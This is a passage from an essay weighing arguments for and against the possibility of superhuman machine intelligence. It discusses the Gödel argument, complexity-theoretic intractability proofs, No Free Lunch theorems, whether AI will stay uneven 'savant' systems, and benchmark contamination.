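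The remaining reply is empirical, and Landgrebe and Smith have more evidence here. SWE-bench, a well-known programming test, consists of 2,294 real problems from public software projects, and top models scored nearly 80 per cent on its human-checked subset. OpenAI stopped reporting results on that subset in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Models from several companies could also reproduce some reference solutions, a sign that the answers had been in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, which uses some private code to limit this, leading models scored only about 23 per cent when it came out in 2025. Its tasks were also longer and harder, so the lower scores are not due only to leaked answers.

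Landgrebe and Smith list similar problems elsewhere. Some models could guess multiple-choice options that researchers had hidden, and AI graders prefer longer answers. Some companies privately tested many variants of a model on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena and published only the best. These findings are a good reason to discount particular scores, but they are not evidence that machines lack general ability, as Landgrebe and Smith accept. Landgrebe and Smith predict that when test material is constantly renewed, machines will fail on whatever is absent from their training data. That prediction already looks wrong in its broad form, since AI has proved mathematical conjectures that no human had proved. But mathematics has fixed rules, which makes it a logic system in their sense, so these proofs don't show whether machines can cope with changing conversations and situations.

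### Does a machine have to model the brain?

The premise most open to challenge is that human-level intelligence requires a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means reproducing its internal workings, from simulating it in the weaker sense of producing the same results by any method. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without modelling their brains. Rapaport says most AI researchers want to produce the same results. There is also no single exact target to copy, because human intelligence covers a range and a machine need only fall within it.

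Rapaport also objects to the book's standard of accuracy, which for self-driving cars is the reliability of mathematical proof. Human drivers do not meet that standard, and a sensible test would be whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. The book also claims that complex systems do not meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model, which leaves open that someone will devise a new type. Rapaport concludes that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current techniques.

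There is a further problem in the step from non-ergodicity to failure of learning. Suppose a mint makes two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that does so 10 per cent of the time. Someone picks a coin at random and tosses it forever. Over all possible histories, the average is 50 per cent heads, but in any single history it settles at 90 or at 10. The process is non-ergodic by the definition above. Yet anyone who watches the first hundred tosses can tell which coin it is, and can then predict the later tosses correctly nine times out of ten. The gamble is also non-ergodic, and two lines of arithmetic describe it completely. Landgrebe and Smith say that such simple cases do not carry over to real complex systems, which is fair, but then something other than non-ergodicity must be doing the damage. The real obstacle is change that past experience gives no hint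 of. (The theory of AIXI, for its part, does not assume ergodicity at all.)

People face that obstacle too. Each person learns from one unrepeatable life, with a brain that evolution shaped in past environments. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the brain can respond suitably to new situations without any preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. If so, a physical system can handle a non-ergodic world without anyone having written down a mathematical model of that world. Engineers also use training to build systems they cannot describe in equations. To exclude machines, Landgrebe and Smith would need to identify something in how the brain learns that no algorithm could have, and their appeal to complexity does not do that. They think no training data could exist for practical skills that operate below consciousness, but a robot can generate data by practising.

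Their argument is more convincing as a warning than as a proof of impossibility. Models often do worse when conditions change, and high scores on a fixed test can hide this. Researchers have to measure how much worse the models do and for how long.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that contains basic arithmetic leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine can apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that contains basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G, F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

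The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and Penrose in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), used this result to argue that minds are not computers. Simplified, the argument runs:

1. Suppose a program could prove exactly what a human mathematician can. The statements it can prove are then the theorems of some formal system F.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
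3. She can therefore see that G is true.
4. F cannot prove G.
5. So she can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition.

Because F could be any system, no program matches her. The argument still has supporters, and *mind mechanism and materialism* (2025) puts it first among the challenges to the view that the mind is a computer.

The usual objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised as early as 1960, is that the mathematician may not know that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can normally prove that conditional too. The mathematician is ahead only if she also knows that F is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows F cannot prove. Mathematicians are confident that the ordinary axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but F has to capture everything she could ever prove.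 It might be billions of lines long, and she might not recognise it as a description of herself. Experts have also been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms of his own logic until 1902, when he learned that Bertrand Russell had derived a contradiction from them.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made the same point without mathematics, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, and it appears to be true. Nobody would conclude from this that everyone else has a mental power Lucas lacks. Any reasoner, human or mechanical, can have a blind spot about itself that outsiders do not share.

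Penrose answers that individual slips do not matter, because his argument concerns what mathematicians would accept as beyond doubt after careful checking. He thinks they can know that the methods they use to reach such results are sound, meaning that they never lead to a false result. Chalmers replied in 1995 that any reasoner that assumes it knows itself to be sound runs into a contradiction, whether or not it is a computer. If that is right, the contradiction is no reason to reject the idea that minds are computers. The argument then leaves two possibilities, neither of which Gödel's theorem favours: either no program captures human mathematical ability, or some program does and people cannot prove that it is consistent.

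*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies the theorem to language models and argues that further training cannot remove the limit. It argues that every training step changes the model's weights and so produces a new finite system with its own undecidable proposition, and that no finite number of steps removes them all. Even if this is right, the limit separates machines from people only if people are free of it. A language model also need not behave like a formal system that deduces theorems from axioms. It can guess, make mistakes and correct them, as mathematicians do.

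Known physics also gives little support to Penrose's view that quantum processes let brains outdo computers. Fox explains that a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system, and that an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, even if it takes exponentially longer. Penrose therefore has to rely on undiscovered physics.

The AI proofs of 2026 count against a looser idea often paired with the Gödel argument, that finding a deep proof takes an insight machines cannot have. They do not refute the Gödel argument, because a computer-checked proof is a derivation within some formal system, and Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines can produce those. Their claim is about the Gödel sentence, which the system cannot prove. Yet almost all published mathematics fits inside standard formal systems, so a machine could outdo every mathematician at ordinary research even if Penrose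 were right. Failing to prove the Gödel sentence might matter under Good's strict definition, but Bostrom's allows such exceptions.

### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that even if a program for human-level intelligence exists, finding it might take too long. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread", though they accept that cognition may be a form of computation and that building it is possible in principle.

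Their proof uses an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer has perfect data and free use of every learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs of a situation *s* and a behaviour *b* that a human might show in it, drawn from a distribution D. The problem, called AI-by-Learning, is this:

*Given* a number K and a way of sampling from D, *find* a program A, of length at most K, that with probability at least δ(n) satisfies

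Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that are human-like in situation *s*. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like in each situation, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The margin ε and the chance of success δ can both be very small, as long as they shrink no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

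The proof links this to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples of the form (x, y), where y is a single bit, and a guarantee that either some short, efficient program predicts y from x every time or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method solves every case unless some widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false.

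Suppose an efficient method M solved AI-by-Learning. One could run M several times on the Perfect-vs-Chance samples, treating each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour", then test the resulting programs on fresh samples and keep the best. If that program did clearly better than chance, a perfect program must exist; if not, almost certainly none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so M cannot exist.

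"Intractable" here means that the number of steps needed grows far faster than the size of the situations. If each extra bit doubled the work, a situation of 300 bits, fewer than 40 characters of text, would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like in easy tests but fails rigorous ones. Building separate models of language, perception and other abilities and then joining them would not help, because if the parts and the joining were both tractable, the whole would be too.

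### Which distributions the proof covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts Hirahara's result but finds that the meaning of D changes during the argument. The problem description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof D is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn human behaviour very well yet be useless on the strange distributions that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The theorem therefore shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew in broad terms, but not that human behaviour is among the unlearnable ones.

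He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with another task. The mathematics would not change if D described ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the same reasoning would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable. Neural networks have done this well since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling dark images from bright ones by their average brightness.

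Human behaviour has structure that arbitrary distributions lack. People who play chess make legal moves, and natural images have regular patterns. Learning methods succeed by favouring certain patterns in advance. The design of convolutional networks, for example, suits them to photographs. Guerzhoy compares the error of ignoring this structure to calling a particular logic puzzle intractable because its general class is, even though that puzzle may belong to an easy subclass.

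One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, at least with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include unlearnable cases. For instance, someone might encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no machine could learn to predict the result without the key. But no other person could predict it either, and the example has little to do with intelligence. If the data included the person's working, or the code of the algorithm she was following, the task might become easy. Guerzhoy argues that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but does not claim to have shown that it is learnable.

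His criticism can go further. Intractability is a property of a family of problems, not of a single problem with a fixed answer. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program generates human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignored the data and printed that program would solve the human case immediately. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists mathematically, so no proof can show that learning the human distribution alone is intractable. A better theorem would need to define a family of distributions that an engineer could not tell apart from the human one beforehand, and show that the family as a whole is hard to learn. That would require much more knowledge of human behaviour than anyone has.

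Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds a dilemma for physicalists, who hold that everything about people is physical. If no physical process can tractably produce creatures with human-level language, then their existence on Earth means that either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check, and most experts reject it. The dilemma does not quite apply to the Ingenia theorem, which concerns learning from samples of behaviour, because evolution did not work from such samples. It is a better objection to the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable by every route, although the selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom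 describe makes the unlikely event easier to accept than it first appears.

Complexity theory may still constrain AI in other ways. Modern cryptography depends on problems that seem to be hard in practice as well as in theory. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it argues that, because the theory's results mostly concern fully general solutions, they tell us nothing practical about the limits of AI or of people. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that AI now provides most of the benefits that P = NP would bring, while codes remain unbreakable.

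### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the most famous argument against thinking machines, but it has no bearing on whether they could outperform people. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a closed room and answering written Chinese questions by following English instructions that referred only to the shapes of the characters. Fluent readers outside could not tell his answers from a native speaker's. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Philosophers still dispute this, but superintelligence is a matter of performance, and the thought experiment assumes that the program's answers are as good as a person's.

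### Which kind of possibility each argument denies

The arguments apply to different senses of "possible". None of them finds a contradiction in the idea of a superintelligent machine.

| Argument | Kind of possibility it denies | What its defenders grant |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, non-ergodic systems | That human engineers can develop the machine | The mind is physical, and a computer could run an adequate model if anyone had one |
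| Gödel's theorem | That the laws of physics allow a *computer* to match a mind | In Penrose's version, a device using other physics might do it |
| Ingenia theorem | That learning can find the program with realistic resources | Cognition may be computation, and the program exists |
| Chinese room | None, as far as performance is concerned | A program could answer as well as a person |

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is the hardest to classify. They call their claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI "modal and universal", which makes it sound like a law of nature. But their reasons concern what people can measure and write down, and they accept that their view is compatible with simulation in principle. Those reasons support an argument about engineering, which could be overturned by a discovery in mathematics or a training method that copes with change.

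Only the Gödel argument, then, challenges possibility in principle, and only for computers, not for machines of every kind. The other two concern what people can discover and have the resources to do. Sceptical arguments are often about such practical limits. Guerzhoy sorted the best-known ones about language models and found that surprisingly many concern whether a system can learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data, even when their authors seemed to be claiming more. Learnability can differ between skills, so a sceptic who is wrong about language may still be right about something else.

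## The case that capable machines will stay savants

If some skills are much harder for machines to learn than others, AI might overtake people in most fields and stay behind them in a few indefinitely. Several writers expect something like this, but their claims differ, and a reader can accept any one of them and reject the others. Schneider argues only that AI could become superintelligent without first matching humans evenly across skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict that machines will keep some weaknesses however capable they become. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that specialists outperform generalists and that developers should stop pursuing generality.

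### Surpluses that nobody would remove

Unlike a chatbot, a normal adult can hold only about three to seven items in working memory and cannot write a ten-page paper in seconds. To turn a chatbot into an AGI in the strict sense, one that matches a normal human, designers would have to slow it down and restrict its recall. Schneider finds it hard to see why they would "tamp down" an ability just to meet a definition. Even if they fixed every weakness, the chatbot would still be better than a normal human in several respects.

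Schneider's examples are chatbots of the GPT-4 generation, but her argument applies to any system with useful abilities beyond the human level. Developers may remove an ability to save money or make a product safer, but such cuts would produce a humanlike mix of abilities only by coincidence. She is very probably right that strict AGI is not a necessary stage.

Savant systems have deficits as well as surpluses, but they may not stay that way. Developers have good reason to remove the deficits, since customers will pay for a chatbot that fabricates less. However, Schneider thinks some deficits are characteristic of language models as a class, much as certain biases are characteristic of human reasoning. For example, fabrication may come from the same extrapolation from patterns that makes these models good at conversation, in which case it could last as long as the design does. She adds that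 symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, don't fabricate in this way, and that a hybrid of the two designs might become superintelligent. Her term "hyperintelligence" covers both savant systems and superintelligences, and she uses it in a larger thesis about a "global brain" that includes people.

In the five-domain example, suppose developers raised four of System A's scores from 60 to 100 and left the fifth at 500. System A would then have no deficits, so it would stop being a savant system without ever having been a strict AGI. Schneider's argument is equally compatible with this outcome and with permanent lopsidedness.

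### Intelligence without a ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made an early case for the stronger claim that machines will always be worse than people at something. He compared a scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and predicted that AIs would exceed people in many respects but that "no one entity will do all we do better".

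A machine could be better than people at every task on a list even if nobody could combine the results into one score, so the prediction does not follow from the lack of a scale. Kelly therefore needs another premise, which he takes from engineering. Every design involves trade-offs, he argues, so a machine that does everything cannot do each thing as well as a specialised one.

Suppose he is right about that. Five specialist programs each score 500 in their own domain, and one general program scores 300 in all five, where a typical human scores 100. Each specialist beats the general program in its own domain, but the general program still scores three times as high as a typical human in every domain. Trade-offs that keep a general machine behind specialised ones need not prevent it from being superintelligent, because superintelligence is a comparison with people.

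Kelly also appeals to the history of physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. This is evidence for his view, although manufacturers have had little reason to build one that does. A computer can also load a new program more easily than a crane can take on a new job.

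Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more carefully against a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Anyone who wants a single score has to list the types of task, weight them and choose a formula. For every set of choices, they argue, there is another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. Taking humans as the standard does not help, because humans also have selective strengths and cannot, for example, detect electrical fields in water. An ape, meanwhile, presumably has general intelligence even though it is bad at spelling.

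Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree with Schneider that strict AGI would be unnecessary even if intelligence had a scale. By analogy, every hiker who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarter mark, but not all take the same path. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further and deny that intelligence has a well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

In the five-domain example, let *w* be the weight of the domain in which System A scores 500, and let the other four domains share the remaining weight. A's weighted average is

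500*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 440*w*.

With equal weights, *w* is 0.2 and System A comes first. A falls behind System B's 130 if *w* is below about 0.16, and behind the typical human's 100 if *w* is below about 0.09. The scores don't determine which weight is correct, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that A's rank is arbitrary. The same holds whenever each side is better at something, which is always true when comparing a savant system with people. But no choice of weights puts the typical human ahead of B.

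### Whether some weakness will always remain

The argument about rankings therefore does not show that a system better than humans in every domain is unlikely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make that prediction separately, expecting AI to remain a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman abilities with subhuman ones in patterns unfamiliar in humans. *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, presents Chilson's earlier view that serious deficits and superhuman skills will come "inseparably" together. The 2026 paper says more cautiously that AI is *likely* to be strange.

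Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main reason is that AI has a different architecture from the brain. As long as it does, they think, people will probably keep some areas of advantage. They support this with adversarial examples, which are images altered too subtly for people to notice but enough to make a program misidentify the object. They attribute these errors to a different method of recognition, whereas many critics treat them as proof that the program understands nothing. They cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. One should therefore expect the programs' errors to differ from human errors.

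That is a good reason to expect strange mistakes, but we can't infer from it how many there will be. Suppose a program misreads 10 photographs in a thousand, and those 10 are easy for people, while a person misreads 50. The program is still better at reading photographs, despite its blind spot. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly say that a bizarre failure at one task does not disprove outstanding general intelligence, just as optical illusions do not disprove ours. By the same reasoning, such a failure need not disprove superintelligence. A different architecture also doesn't guarantee people a lasting advantage, as chess programs show.

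The number of domains also matters. Suppose a machine has a 95 per cent chance of exceeding people in any given domain, and its success in one domain is independent of its success in the others. Its chance of exceeding people in every domain is 77 per cent if there are five domains (0.95⁵), but only 0.6 per cent if there are a hundred (0.95¹⁰⁰). So if intelligence has a great many dimensions, a machine that exceeds people in all of them may be unlikely. The same machine would still have about a 99 per cent chance of exceeding people in at least 90 of the hundred domains. Exceeding them in every domain also becomes more likely if a machine's abilities tend to rise together, as test scores suggest people's do.

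The prediction that machines will have lasting weaknesses is thus a plausible objection to superintelligence on Good's strict definition, but a much weaker one on Bostrom's, which allows exceptions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do say that a savant-like system is more likely than one that outperforms people in virtually all intellectual tasks, but a difference in architecture is too general a reason to support that claim. They would need to identify which important abilities machines will continue to lack, and why. They briefly mention limits in data and optimisation, everyday vision and manual dexterity, each of which can be tested.

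### Are people general?

LeCun, a Turing Prize winner and one of Goldfeder's co-authors, makes a different argument against the idea of general intelligence. In December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans themselves. He said that people are terrible at chess, for instance, because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

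Goldfeder and colleagues expand on this with the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time. He is good at chess compared with other people, but it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. People find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. The paper attributes this to evolution, which equipped people for survival in the physical world. Within that range, people adapt very well, and they hardly notice what lies outside it.

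Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in what it learns. But he calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks brains and large AI models both come close to this. He found it remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

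Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people are neither general nor universal in these senses. Even if brains could in theory compute anything, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The fraction is certainly tiny, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) ways to assign a yes or a no to every combination of *n* yes-or-no features. Three features give 256 ways, and twenty give a number more than 315,000 digits long.

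Each side has a point, but neither definition of "general" helps much with the question of savants. Hassabis's is easy to satisfy, since an ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could run any program. But that ability would not help the laptop find the right program for a given job, so a machine could be general in his sense and still have serious gaps in practice. Goldfeder and colleagues set a standard that no finite system could meet, but superintelligence requires superiority only in the domains people care about.

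The claim that people are narrow specialists who are poor even at chess also counts against the view that machines will stay savants. If this is true, a machine needs less breadth to outperform people across their whole range. It could surpass them without being universal, which makes superintelligence look easier to achieve.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to mathematics. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the first of the No Free Lunch theorems. In the simplest version, which covers questions with two possible answers, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of one half on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

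Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are eight kinds. These features determine whether a bowl is tasty. Suppose someone has tried six kinds and disliked them all, leaving two untried kinds, X and Y. Four functions from kinds of bowl to verdicts still fit the evidence. For each function, the table shows how many of the two untried kinds each of three learners would predict correctly.

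| The truth about X and Y | Predicts both bad | Predicts both tasty | Predicts X bad, Y tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| X bad, Y tasty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X tasty, Y bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both tasty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average with equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average if "both bad" has a weight of 70% and the others 10% each | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

With equal weights, the learner that continues the pattern and the one that expects the opposite both do as well as a coin toss. Once "both bad" becomes more likely than the rest, the learner that continues the pattern gets 80 per cent right and its opposite gets 20 per cent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that equal weighting amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, because however many bad bowls someone has eaten, the next is still as likely to be tasty as not.

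Strictly, a certain symmetry in the weights is enough. If "both bad" and "both tasty" each had a weight of 40 per cent and the two mixed cases had 10 per cent each, every learner would still average one correct answer, because each untried kind would have an even chance of being tasty.

Goldfeder and colleagues cite a related theorem about search, in which a program looks for the best option by trying one after another. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that all search methods perform equally well on average over a finite set of problems exactly when the problems are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling which option gets which score, in any of its problems, always gives a problem that is also in the set. A set of smooth landscapes fails this condition. Someone looking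 for a summit on a smooth landscape can usually make progress by walking uphill, but that would not help if the heights were shuffled. Igel and Toussaint report that the classes of problems people meet in practice are also unlikely to satisfy the condition.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says he meant equal weighting as a tool for comparing algorithms, not as a description of the world. He warns that unequal weights do not by themselves justify any particular algorithm. If the weights in the oatmeal example favoured "both tasty", the learner that continues the pattern would do worst. Anyone who defends a general learner by appealing to real-world structure therefore has to show that the structure suits that learner.

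*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) offers evidence of this kind. At most about one random string of bits in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. Real data from many fields, by contrast, can be compressed a great deal, and neural networks are also biased towards simple patterns. The researchers rearranged tables of data, on subjects including airline delays and online clicks, into images. Networks designed for photographs learned to predict the answers, although the tables had no spatial layout. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and so did similar untrained models with random weights.

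These results do not prove that the future will contain simple patterns. Wolpert objects that attempts to refute his theorems with measures of complexity assume that simple problems are more likely. His objection is logically correct, but people make the same assumption whenever they learn from experience, so it cannot explain why machines would stay behind people.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald still accept a weaker result that needs no weighting: every algorithm that learns from data alone will fail in some situation where another such algorithm would succeed. So no machine that learns this way can be best at everything conceivable. The same would be true of any such algorithm a human brain might run. Also, the situations where a machine fails may be patternless ones that nobody cares about.

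The theorem does not favour specialists in general either. A specialist that excels at one kind of problem still does no better than chance on average across all problems, weighted equally. The theorem also compares methods of learning, not finished systems, and one method can produce many specialists. Goldblum and colleagues note that neural networks have replaced older methods designed separately for text and for images, and that a single design, the transformer, now handles a wide range of tasks. Most of this evidence concerns designs that developers train afresh for each task, although the paper also cites one transformer model that performed well on many problems. The evidence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that a single finished system can replace the specialists.

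### Finite resources and competing tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform it. They see the same pattern in biology, where an organism with traits for many environments is never ideally suited to any. In markets, they expect buyers to neglect AI systems that are too costly or inaccurate for the work.

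The argument about energy assumes that a system learns every task separately. Suppose instead that each of a hundred tasks requires 90 units of training in general skills, such as language and arithmetic, and 10 units specific to that task. Training a hundred separate specialists would take 10,000 units. Training one system that learned the general skills only once would take 1,090, so a developer with a fixed budget could train it far longer on every task.

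Sharing can also do harm. Learning one task can make a system worse at another, which researchers call negative transfer. This can happen when the two tasks require opposite changes to the same parameters. For example, a system might have a single adjustable number, *z*, and do one task perfectly when *z* is 1 and another when *z* is −1. If the error on each task is the squared distance from the ideal value, the best compromise is *z* = 0, which gives an error of 1 on both tasks, whereas two specialists would make no error. But a system that can tell which task it faces can avoid the conflict by storing both values and switching between them.

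Goldfeder and colleagues argue that folding proteins and folding laundry are jobs for two different AIs, because a system that does both is unlikely to match a specialist at either. They make an exception for a system that develops specialised parts inside itself, which they concede is possible. Some large models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters.

The exception greatly weakens the argument against superintelligence. Bostrom's definition does not require a system to be uniform inside, and the paper itself describes the brain as "a system of systems". Specialised parts take up memory and need training, so resources still limit how many a system can have, but better hardware raises that limit.

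The record of existing systems is mixed. AlphaFold, the main example Goldfeder and colleagues give, predicted protein structures far more accurately than earlier programs because its developers designed and trained it for that one task. AlphaZero, a 2018 program from the same company, used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go, and beat a leading specialised program in each. But its developers trained a separate network for each game, and Goldfeder and colleagues attribute successes of this kind to strong structure the tasks share. Both cases suggest that training for a particular task still helps, even when the learning method is general.

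### Learning speed as the goal

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of AGI. A system qualifies if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they cannot. They measure this intelligence by how fast a system acquires new skills rather than by a fixed list of abilities, because new tasks keep appearing and no list would be complete. They favour training on unlabelled data and systems that build an internal model of the world for planning, but their definition does not depend on any particular design.

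Measuring learning speed doesn't avoid the problem of how to weight tasks. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and surgery in 100 hours, while another takes 20 hours for each. The first is slower by arithmetic mean (50.5 hours against 20) but faster by geometric mean (10 hours against 20). Which tasks to include is also unclear, because the measure covers only tasks that have "utility", a term left for others to define. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object to a ranking by learning speed just as they object to one by performance.

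The proposal also conflicts with the idea that capable machines will stay savants. A machine that could learn to exceed people at *any* human task would have no permanent deficit. If it needed an hour for each new skill and forgot nothing, after six weeks it could outperform people at a thousand tasks, far more than any person ever masters. If learning one skill erased another, the machine would be a savant at any given moment, but its owner could keep a separate copy for each skill.

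## The case that general ability is rising beneath the unevenness

Many researchers accept that AI systems are uneven but do not expect this to keep them behind people in any field for long. They think current systems are already broad and their abilities improve together, so the unevenness only determines the order in which those abilities pass the human level. Genewein and colleagues, who expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year, which could raise many abilities at once. This growth comes from better hardware, companies buying more of it, and algorithms that make better use of it.

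A hypothetical system scores 140 in writing, 90 in planning and 60 in vision, where a typical person scores 100 in each, and it gains 20 points a year in all three. Its planning passes the human level after six months and its vision after two years, by which time its writing has reached 180. It ends up ahead of people in all three without ever having a human-like profile, much as Schneider predicts. But if its vision stays at 60, it remains a savant however well it writes. Defenders of this view therefore need to show not only that current systems are broad, but also that abilities rise together and that no important one stays below the human level.

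### The claim that human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published an article by Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argue that human-level machine intelligence already exists by any reasonable criterion. The engineer Karthik Duraisamy (2026) summarises their case in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*. They define general intelligence as breadth combined with depth, without requiring perfection or universality. Critics often demand that an AGI be able to do almost everything a human can, but Chen and his co-authors object that this doesn't specify which human. If the standard is a composite of all the world's experts, no actual person meets it, and a physicist can be intelligent without matching Einstein.

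This is a good answer to critics who compare AI with the best specialist in each field, but a weaker one to critics who point to things that nearly everyone can do. For example, a typical adult who learns a colleague's name on Monday still knows it on Friday. If a model cannot do this without outside help, comparing it with one ordinary person is enough to show the gap. That gap would rule out strict AGI, though not AGI in the plain sense.

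Duraisamy accepts most of the article but qualifies the label, calling current systems a "jagged" and "operational" general intelligence. They are jagged because they perform like experts on many cognitive tasks but fail at some others, and operational because he thinks they should be judged by what they do. He expects the word "jagged" to become unnecessary before long. He also notes that the biggest gains often come from the software around a model, which lets it run code, look things up and check its own results, so a product can sometimes make up for a weakness in its model.

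An older objection comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that test scores measure skill rather than intelligence, and that developers can produce skill with enough training data (recounted in Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). A machine trained this way in every domain people care about would still be a superintelligence on Bostrom's definition, but its developers would have had to develop each skill separately. Progress should be much easier if a single underlying ability supports many skills, and several research groups have looked for signs of such an ability in the scores.

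### A general factor in machines

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single variable, general intelligence, explains this. Psychologists still disagree about whether any such cause exists, but the statistical pattern is well established. They call it the general factor: a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many different tests. If *k* tests all correlate with one another at *r*, the largest dimension accounts for this share of the variation:

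(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*.

Twelve tests that correlate at 0.5, which is about the human figure, give 54 per cent.

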